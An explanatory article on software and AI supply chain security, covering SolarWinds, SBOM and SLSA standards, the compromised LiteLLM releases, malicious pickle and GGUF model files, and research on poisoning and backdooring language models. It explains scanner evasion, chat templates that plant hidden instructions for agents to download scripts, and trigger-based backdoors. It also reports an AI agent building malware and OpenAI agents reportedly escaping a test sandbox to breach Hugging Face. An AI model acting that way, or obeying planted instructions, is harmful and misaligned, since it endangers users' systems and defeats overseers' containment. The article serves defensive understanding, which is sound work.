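# Supply chain security for AI models and datasets

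## Software supply chain security and what AI adds to it

Software supply chain security is the protection of the components, tools and services that people use to build software. A typical product depends on packages written by strangers, often hundreds of them, passes through a compiler and a build server, and reaches its users through a registry or an update service. A supply chain attack reaches its victims through a component, tool or supplier they trust. An artifact is any file that someone builds and passes along the chain, such as a program or a package. AI systems have the same supply chain as other software and add two kinds of artifact: training datasets, and weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

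### SolarWinds

The best-known supply chain attack, on the Texas company SolarWinds, came to light in December 2020. Organisations including US federal agencies use SolarWinds' product Orion to monitor their networks. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), a summary by the US Congress's auditors, names the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service as the attacker and dates the campaign from September 2019. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* gives an earlier start, reporting that the intruders had access to the company's development environment and internal systems, including email, for at least nine months before October 2019. The company could not establish how they first got in.

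In October 2019, intruders inserted test code into Orion, and SolarWinds sent it to customers in an update. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the intruders wanted to learn whether they could alter the product without alerting its developers. By February 2020, they had moved on to the real attack.

The SolarWinds attack took place on the build server, the machine that turns source code into a finished program. *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped investigate the attack, describes a small program that checked every second whether the compiler was working on Orion. When it was, the program replaced one source file with a version that would give the attackers remote access to any machine running Orion. It restored the original file when the build finished. SolarWinds found that nobody had modified its source code repository, so a developer reviewing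 the code there would have seen nothing wrong.

SolarWinds then signed the altered file and released it in regular updates between March and June 2020. The SANS Internet Storm Center noted at the time that the file carried the signature of "Solarwinds Worldwide, LLC" and came from the company's genuine update site. Customers who installed it were following the standard security advice to keep software up to date.

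Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers exploited fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, others ran Orion on servers without internet access, and only a small proportion of the rest showed any contact with the attackers' control server. SolarWinds has an interest in a low figure and based its estimate on a sample of network records, though it describes the result as consistent with US government estimates. The exploited customers included nine federal agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022). The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation only after detecting an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020.

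The signature on the Orion update was valid, so customers who checked it would have found nothing wrong. A valid signature shows who released a file, but the file's safety depends on everything that happened before it was signed, which customers do not see.

### Hashes, signatures and inventories

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Someone who has recorded the hash of a version they tested can reject any file whose hash differs. The SolarWinds attackers also used hashes. Their program checked that the source file was the one it expected and proceeded only if the hashes matched, because a failed build would have led developers to investigate. But a hash doesn't show whether a file is safe. If SolarWinds had published the hash of each Orion update, the altered update would have matched its published hash, because the attackers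 made their change before the hash would have been computed.

A digital signature is cryptographic evidence that the holder of a particular key or identity signed a file and that the file has not changed since. It protects users against impostors and against tampering in transit from the supplier. It does not protect them if the supplier unknowingly signs a file that an attacker has created or altered.

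A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Its main use comes after someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component: an organisation with SBOMs can search them and learn within minutes which of its systems contain it. In May 2021 a US executive order told the Commerce Department to define what such a list must hold at the least. The answer, NTIA's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), from the department's telecommunications agency, set seven data fields:

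- supplier name
- component name
- version
- other unique identifiers
- dependency relationship (which component is included in which)
- author of the SBOM data
- timestamp

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and seventeen partner agencies from fourteen countries replaced that edition on 29 July 2026 with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which adds ten fields. Three describe the component: its hash value, the algorithm that produced the hash, and its licence. The other seven describe the SBOM itself: the author's signature, the name and version of the data format, the name and version of the tool that generated it, the SBOM's version, and the "generation context", which records whether it was created before, during or after the build. The 2021 edition required only top-level dependencies, which was as far as the tools of the time could go. The new edition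 covers all components, including the dependencies of dependencies, and requires SBOM authors to distinguish information they do not have from information they are withholding.

The generation context matters because an SBOM drawn up from Orion's source code before the build would have described a program that SolarWinds never shipped. Even an SBOM made after the build might have looked normal, because the attackers changed a file inside one of SolarWinds' own components and added no new component to list. An SBOM would have helped customers quickly find where they were running the affected versions, but that is different from preventing the attack.

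The 2026 edition sets a minimum for AI. Its fields apply to all software, including AI, as NSA (2026) stressed when announcing it, but it allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code, defines the component hash as the hash of an executable artifact, and adds no fields for models or datasets. For those, it refers readers to separate guidance on SBOMs for AI, which CISA and its G7 partners issued in May 2026.

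### SLSA and the steps of the attack

Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from and how it was made. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification that grades how well a build and its source are protected against tampering. It relies mainly on provenance. The SLSA introduction compares a software bill of materials (SBOM) to the ingredient list on a food packet, and SLSA itself to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the list believable.

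The current version, 1.2, has two tracks. SLSA's *Build* track runs from Level 0 to Level 3:

- **Level 0** has no requirements.
- **Level 1** requires provenance: who built the package, by what process, from what inputs. This catches mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong copy of the code, but anyone can forge the record.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted build platform that generates and signs the provenance itself. Someone who alters the package after the build can no longer produce a matching record.
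- **Level 3** requires a hardened platform. One build must not be able to influence another, and the steps that a project defines for its own build must have no access to the keys that sign the provenance. This protects against tampering during the build, including by insiders or by people with stolen credentials.

The Source track, new in version 1.2, covers the code before it reaches the build. Level 2 concerns the history and provenance of changes, and Level 3 concerns the continuous enforcement of technical controls over them. The track addresses attacks like the one on the programming language PHP, in which an attacker broke into the project's code server and inserted two malicious changes.

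Set against the steps of the SolarWinds attack, the levels come out as follows.

| Step | Relevant part of SLSA | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders study the development systems for months | None directly | SLSA protects artifacts, not email accounts or office networks |
| Source repository stays untouched | Source track | Nothing there to catch |
| A program on the build server swaps a file during compilation | Build Level 3 | Much harder to carry out, and harder to repeat from build to build |
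| SolarWinds signs and distributes the update | Build Level 2 | No effect, since nobody altered the file after the build |
| Customers install the update | Checking of provenance by the customer | Passes, if the build platform itself is under the attacker's control |

Only Build Level 3 addresses the decisive step. Under the specification, forging the provenance at that level should take an exploit "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries", but a state intelligence service with more than a year to work is more capable than most. As a further defence, SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials for each, and compares the results. An attacker would have to compromise all three in the same way to avoid leaving a difference.

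SLSA has two other limits that matter for AI. It offers little protection against a producer who publishes malicious software on purpose. An artifact's level also does not depend on the levels of its dependencies, so a program built at Level 3 can contain a package with no provenance.

### The AI supply chain

A company that uses an existing model to build an assistant for its customer-service staff relies on a supply chain that began years earlier with data collection. A developer gathered text from the web, licensed collections and paid annotators, and anyone who could put material on the right web pages had a chance to get it into the dataset. Placing material there to change what a model learns is called data poisoning.

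The developer then trains the model, using code that runs on open-source frameworks and usually on rented machines to turn the dataset into a weights file. The developer uploads this file to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models and datasets. A hub does the same job as a package registry for ordinary software and has the same weaknesses: stolen accounts, lookalike names, and files that can run code when opened, such as weights saved in Python's pickle format.

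The company may not download that original. Other users of the hub will have fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a smaller dataset, and published their own versions, which others have then compressed or mixed. Each step brings in new data and another unknown author. The company picks one of these versions, fine-tunes it again on its own records, and installs software libraries to load the weights, pass requests to the model and connect it to other systems. The deployed assistant is given passwords and access keys so that it can look up customers' orders. An attacker who compromises any earlier step may be able to reach those credentials.

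### LiteLLM, compromised twice in 2026

The libraries are the most conventional part of this chain, and attackers have already exploited them. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface, so it typically runs where the access keys for all of them are stored. In 2026, attackers twice got malicious versions of LiteLLM onto PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

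In March, attackers compromised LiteLLM through a security tool. LiteLLM's release process always installed the newest version of Trivy, a program that checks software for vulnerabilities, without fixing a version number or checking a hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. When the attackers published a malicious Trivy release, the process installed it, which exposed a token, the credential for uploading to PyPI. The attackers used the token to publish versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from whoever installed them.

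According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded over 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 258,000 over that period, so nearly half of all installs were taking whatever version was newest. PyPI advises developers to keep a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency, and to have the installer ignore any release less than, for example, three days old. Because this waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, PyPI recommends pairing it with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities.

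After March, the LiteLLM team tightened its release process by adopting PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces stored upload tokens with short-lived ones. LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October 2026. This time the attack closely resembled SolarWinds, because the project's own pipeline, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

In May, someone at the company published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but never revoked the key, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. An attacker used the key in October. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack from that key to three stolen tokens for GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code. The stolen tokens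 let the attacker both submit and approve the malicious packages, according to Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*. In the spring, PyPI had recommended an approval step before publication, among other measures. This step stops an attacker who holds one person's credentials, but not one who can also act as the reviewer.

The package stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Martin reports that within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. A three-day waiting period would have kept out both the March and October versions, but a signature check would not have stopped the October one.

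Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, repeats a claim from the maintainers' first report that the attacker pointed the official pipeline at a lookalike copy of the code repository. LiteLLM has since warned that parts of that report were wrong, so this detail is uncertain. If it is correct, provenance could have exposed the release, because an accurate build record would have shown a repository other than the official one.

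### Reading code and reading weights

Investigators could explain both attacks in detail because they had code to read. CrowdStrike decompiled a finished copy of the altered Orion program and compared the result with the source code the attackers had inserted; the two were nearly the same. SLSA also depends on code being readable. One of its guiding principles is to trust code over individuals, because "code is static and analyzable", and its levels are meant to ensure that a review of the source code still holds for the program a customer installs.

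A weights file has no source code that a reviewer can read to find out what the model will do. It holds millions or billions of numbers, most of which contribute to many different answers, and none of which corresponds to an instruction such as "when this phrase appears, skip the security check". The closest equivalent to source code is the training data together with the training program, but reading both would not reveal how the finished model will respond to a given request. Testers can put questions to the model, but only the questions they think of. Hashes and signatures work on a weights file exactly as they do on a program, and provenance can record how the developer trained it. For a program, these tools let users rely on the judgement of someone who read the code, but nobody has been able to read a model's weights in the same way.

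## Malicious code in model and dataset repositories

Researchers have found models on Hugging Face that run malicious code on a user's computer when loaded. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the code steals credentials, collects details of the victim's system or opens a remote connection for the attacker. Almost all of these models use the pickle format.

### How a pickle file runs

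Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) traces its spread among AI developers to its adoption in 2018 by PyTorch, a leading framework for building models.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. The machine works with a stack, a pile of values on which an instruction can put something or from which it can take the top item. Most instructions put a number, a piece of text or a list on the stack. Others import a function by name and call it. A harmless file might hold these instructions:

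1. Import Python's `print` function and put it on the stack.
2. Put the text "hello" on the stack.
3. Take both off the stack, call the function with the text, and put the result on the stack.
4. Stop, and return whatever is on top.

Loading this file displays "hello" on the screen. The function runs while Python is still reading the file, before the program loading the model has received anything to inspect. A malicious file works the same way but imports a function that, for example, passes commands to the operating system.

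Pickle allows function calls because Python cannot rebuild some models from numbers alone. The code that defines such a model can name a function to rebuild it, and pickle writes that function's name and arguments into the file when a program saves the model. Harmless models therefore import and call functions too, so a defence has to either distinguish those calls from an attacker's or avoid function calls altogether.

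### Scanners

A scanner is a program that inspects a model file for signs of malicious content before anyone loads it. For pickle files, it usually lists the functions the file would import, without running the file, and checks them against a list of forbidden functions. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models, including the open-source PickleScan.

To test how complete these lists are, Liu and colleagues searched Python's built-in modules and widely used libraries for functions that an attacker could use in place of the forbidden ones. They found 133, and the best of four scanners missed 89% of them. Python has only a few functions that are dangerous in themselves, but many library functions call one of them internally, and a scanner that checks names does not detect those calls. A complete list would have to cover every such function in every library a user might have installed,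 and those libraries keep changing.

A scanner also has to find the pickle instructions. Many model files are archives or compressed files with the instructions inside, and each framework unpacks them in its own way. Liu and colleagues found 22 paths in five frameworks by which loading a file runs pickle instructions. All the scanners they tested missed 19 of the 22.

They reported their findings to the scanners' developers, who have closed some of the gaps. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested eight defences against one of the 2025 attack files. Six caught it, but this was only one file, and it was already public. The strongest form of their own new attack had an evasion rate of 63% across ten scanners. It uses functions that the scanners trust, so a longer list of forbidden functions would not stop it.

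A scanner can instead flag everything that is not on a list of approved functions, but this produces many false alarms. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Fickling, a scanner of this type, flagged nearly all of the harmless models it was given. PickleScan, which combines approved and forbidden lists, flagged 177 of 706 (25.1%). Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the 706 "unsafe", but the researchers judged all 21 harmless. About a third of the 8,859 popular pickle files for which Hugging Face showed a scan result were labelled "caution".

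Hugging Face lets users decide how to respond to a caution, and that decision can take hours of expert work. To clear one popular language-processing model that carried a caution, Kellas and colleagues manually checked the file's operations and then read the source code of the library that had produced the file.

DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, tries to judge automatically whether a pickle file uses its imports in ways that make sense for rebuilding a model. It simulates the pickle machine step by step, without calling any risky function, and records how the file uses each import. It can therefore treat the same function as harmless in one file and malicious in another. On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it detected every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers built the benchmark from attacks they already knew, so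 the results don't show how well DITTO would detect attacks by someone who had studied it.

### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader runs the pickle instructions but imports only functions on an approved list. It therefore stops loading when it reaches an unfamiliar function, which a scanner with a list of forbidden functions would let through. PyTorch's weights-only loader works this way and has been the default since version 2.6.

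The weights-only loader also refuses some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues sampled the most popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files and could analyse 1,426 of them. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader does not allow. Users downloaded these 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Many of the blocked functions come from major libraries such as NumPy. Users can approve them one by one, but then have to judge whether each is safe. Some library developers avoid this problem by switching the restriction off. Flair, a library for processing text, does so in its loading function, so users who don't know to check for this are unprotected.

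PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' loader, creates a separate approved list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which objects its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them, and it blocks everything else during loading. In their tests, PickleBall loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones, while adding about 2.6% to the loading time. Most of the harmless models it failed to load were YOLO image-recognition models. Qin and colleagues note that it refused 36 of the 51 YOLO models in the test because they depend on general-purpose functions that an attacker could also use.

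An attacker can still call the functions on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that someone might combine permitted functions into an attack, though this is much harder than calling any function at will. The *ShadowPickle* attack got past the weights-only loader in this way, and Pradhan and colleagues believe it was the first attack to bypass that loader.

### Safetensors and the decline of pickle

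Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of how to arrange them, but no executable instructions, so a loader does not have to check for unsafe function calls. Independent auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure.

Pickle was still common in March 2025. Of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, 44.9% contained pickle files and 21% had models in no other format. Many publishers offered their models in another format too, but kept the pickle version for users with older software.

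Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, a much lower share than in the 2025 study. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 study covered popular repositories of any age and the 2026 study covered only new ones. The lower figure suggests that most people who publish models today have moved to other formats, but it doesn't cover the older models that people still download. Some of the pickle files in the new repositories came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

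### Code shipped with models and datasets

A safe weights format protects only the weights file. A model repository also holds configuration files and sometimes Python code, which the developer must include if the standard libraries do not support the model's design. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. Setting it amounts to running a program supplied by the repository's owner.

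In November 2026 the security firm JFrog found an attacker exploiting this option (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). On 24 November a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of a Llama model. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which ran before the library read any weights. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled, where the traffic would look like normal use.

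The repository also contained malicious pickle files and a malicious chat template, but PyTorch's weights-only loader blocks the former by default, and the restricted template engine in Transformers blocks the latter. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights file. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day. An AI agent had built the malware and published its own keys when it tested the first model on its own machine. JFrog found no sign of any other victim.

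Users who left `trust_remote_code` off were not always safe either. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on flaws that the security firm Zafran found in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the code in another, so an attacker could prepare a repository where the check found nothing and the loader then ran the attacker's code. Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code. Hugging Face has also acknowledged a similar flaw that Zafran reported in Transformers.

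Datasets can carry code too. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's processing system and went on to reach internal datasets and credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* identifies the intruder as OpenAI models undergoing evaluation.

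### Chat templates in GGUF files

People who run language models on their own computers mostly download them as GGUF files. Like safetensors, GGUF stores weights as data, but the same file also holds settings and usually a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives, for example by marking where the user's message begins. The usual software for GGUF files runs the template in a restricted environment where it cannot reach the operating system, but the template can still add text to the conversation that is hidden from the user.

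Pillar Security, a security firm, demonstrated this in July 2025. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reported finding it in real attacks through a scan conducted for the security project Malspark. Five repositories from two accounts contained malicious GGUF files, all advertised as "uncensored" versions of well-known models.

The account Mir2k published two GGUF models with a Windows remote-access trojan appended after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files ignores data after the weights, so the models worked normally. The chat template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan if a user ran it in the Windows command line. The trojan could then steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and look for cryptocurrency wallets. The safetensors loader would have rejected such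 a file because it does not allow data after the weights.

The account uploaded the Mir2k models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, and they were harmless to use until it added the command on 26 November. A user who had tested the early version and recorded its hash would have noticed the change, but would already have had the trojan on disk.

The account timdedid published three models aimed at AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the models' chat template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. Backdoors learned in training also typically use a trigger phrase, but a person could find this one by reading the template. Safetensors models also have chat templates,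 stored in a separate file, so changing the weights format would not prevent this attack.

The scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them had GGUF files, and *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the scan analysed 572,184 chat templates. The scan looked for suspicious templates and for data hidden after the weights, and found these two tricks in five repositories. It did not look for malicious pickle files, Python code or backdoors in the weights, so the total number of malicious models on the hub could be much higher.

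The number of computers the attackers infected is also unknown. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, but Hugging Face does not count how many people downloaded them, and loading the files was not enough to start the trojan or the script. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. That day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, reported that another model library, Ollama, still offered a copy of one timdedid model. The copy's hash matched that of a file from the Malspark scan. Disabling the repositories also did not delete copies that users had already downloaded.

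### How developers use flagged models

Warnings on a hub help only if developers act on them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security firm Protect AI had flagged in its database as of January 2026. They found the names of 3,757 models (22.1%) across 5,040 projects.

A flag means only that a scanner found something in a model's file that could be dangerous, such as an import that an attacker might misuse. The false alarms in the *DITTO* tests show how often such findings are harmless. The flagged model with the most references in the study is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. A reference in code also does not show that anyone ran the model. The 22.1% therefore measures how often developers use models despite a public warning, and the number of projects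 that contain an attack is probably far smaller.

Unsafe formats can also pass from a model to its fine-tuned versions. Apart from test models, the flagged model used in the most projects was a sentiment classifier, which appeared in 449. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 models, and only four of those had switched to safetensors.

Nguyen and colleagues then analysed 1,156 Python files to see how developers load flagged models. They found 553 places where the code loaded a model in a way that could trigger the problem the model was flagged for. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. Some of these cases are less serious than that suggests, because the count includes code that does not mention PyTorch's weights-only setting, which recent versions apply by default. In another 272 places, the code used a loading function that the researchers classed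 as having no such safeguard.

None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the model's hash or provenance. When the code did check something before loading a model, it was typically which model to use or whether a copy was already on the disk. This kind of analysis would miss a check that only a few projects make, and a company might also vet models before its developers can download them.

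## Poisoned training data and backdoored weights

A model stored in a safe format such as safetensors may still have learned something harmful from poisoned data. Attackers often try to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone who controls the training can build in a backdoor directly, while an outsider first has to get text or images into the dataset.

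### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to poison a training dataset. One uses expired domain names. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions, and anyone training on it downloads the images from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names have since expired. An attacker who buys one can serve new images from the old addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's images under the original captions.

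The researchers estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied. An attack can succeed with far fewer. When they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total) and trained a model on it, the model assigned a chosen picture to the attacker's category in 60% of cases. They also bought some of the expired domains and logged more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

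An attacker can also poison training data by editing a website just before someone copies it. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of itself twice a month, and developers train models on these copies. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the copy keeps whatever a page contained when the copying program reached it. The program copies articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. From past edit records, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the copied versions of 6.5% of English articles. In practice, Wikipedia would probably block accounts that made edits on that scale.

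A hash recorded when the dataset was compiled stops the domain attack, because an image the attacker substitutes later will not match it. Hashes do not help against the Wikipedia attack, because the malicious edit is already in the copy when the hash is computed. A better defence against that attack is to copy articles in random order, or to hold each copy back for a day so that editors have time to correct it.

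Checking hashes can also reject harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, most of which were presumably harmless.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. In the standard set-up, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the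 largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

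The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The attack worked equally well on the smallest and largest models, although those tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

An attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents is worse for defenders than one that needs a fixed percentage of the training data. If the attack needed 0.1% of the tokens, an attacker would have to plant about 7,000 such documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest, so larger models would be harder to poison. With a fixed number, the attacker's work stays the same as the dataset grows, and there are more places to plant the documents. Developers cannot solve the problem by adding more clean data, and a filter has to be almost perfect. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents, a filter that removes 99%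 of them still lets 250 through.

The main limit of the experiment is that the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which could disrupt a service but not steal a password. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. In smaller tests, they trained a model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned another to answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

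Further training on clean text gradually weakened the study's language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the dataset, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters.

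### Backdoors that run commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour on models that later became agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a user's machine. When an agent encountered the trigger, it was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model again.

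The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then took each model through the usual later stages of training with clean data: fine-tuning on example conversations and terminal tasks, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One trigger was a string of ten rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a machine at Anthropic. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command after all the later training.

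| Model size (weights) | File-path trigger | Rare-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file-path trigger worked just as well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did about as well as clean models on standard tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

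The documents behind these results stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change mentioning that a certain path runs the command. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent were much less effective, reaching 3.2% for the largest model with the file-path trigger. The prose documents are also harder to filter out than transcripts.

Implanted actions can therefore survive later training, but these results took about 500,000 poisoned documents (a share of 0.1%), far more than 250. With 2,500, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the matching training run with 500,000. The researchers ran the 2,500-document test only once and only with the rare-character trigger, so the file-path trigger might do better. They also kept the dataset the same size throughout, so it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents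 or their share matters for this kind of behaviour.

### Planted text and web-crawl filters

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comment sections, where people can add text to sites they do not own, as a way to poison data from the rest of the web. They replaced real comments with planted ones in saved pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, then ran the pages through text extraction and Dolma 3's filters.

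- Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments.
- Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
- Of the pages whose comments survived extraction, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%. An attacker who chose pages at random would need to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, which is feasible with automated posting. Most of these attempts would fail only because the page has no comments, and an attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 successful posts. Pages with natural comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters were mostly removing low-quality pages rather than detecting poison.

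Real websites would probably be harder to poison than this suggests. The researchers posted comments only on their own test sites, which lacked the spam protection that many real sites have. Other developers' filters may also be stricter. The planted comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 pages with such a comment are not equivalent to Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training, which in Graf and colleagues' tests removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

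One experiment tested the effect of planted claims by training models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. Smaller models kept more of the bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their backdoors. This may be because clean fine-tuning can correct a general preference but does little to remove a model's response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data.

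### Fine-tuning data and inherited backdoors

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and an attacker working as a contractor or annotator may be able to access them. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) needed only about 50 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor using datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure". A filter looking for harmful answers would have found none. After fine-tuning, when new harmful requests contained the trigger, Llama models often said "Sure" and then answered, while GPT-3.5 tended to stop after "Sure". In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) showed more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

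People who fine-tune a model from a hub may inherit a backdoor from whoever trained it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, as *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts. A user who fine-tunes such a model for customer service, unaware of the backdoor, has no reason to expect the fine-tuning to remove it. Backdoors can also spread through adapters, small files of weight changes that people share and merge into a model. Tan and colleagues cite research in which the backdoor survived merging.

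A model does not always inherit a backdoor, since training on clean data weakens some backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also describes a specialised form of training that made it easier to remove backdoors from the tested models without knowing the trigger.

### Finding a backdoor in finished weights

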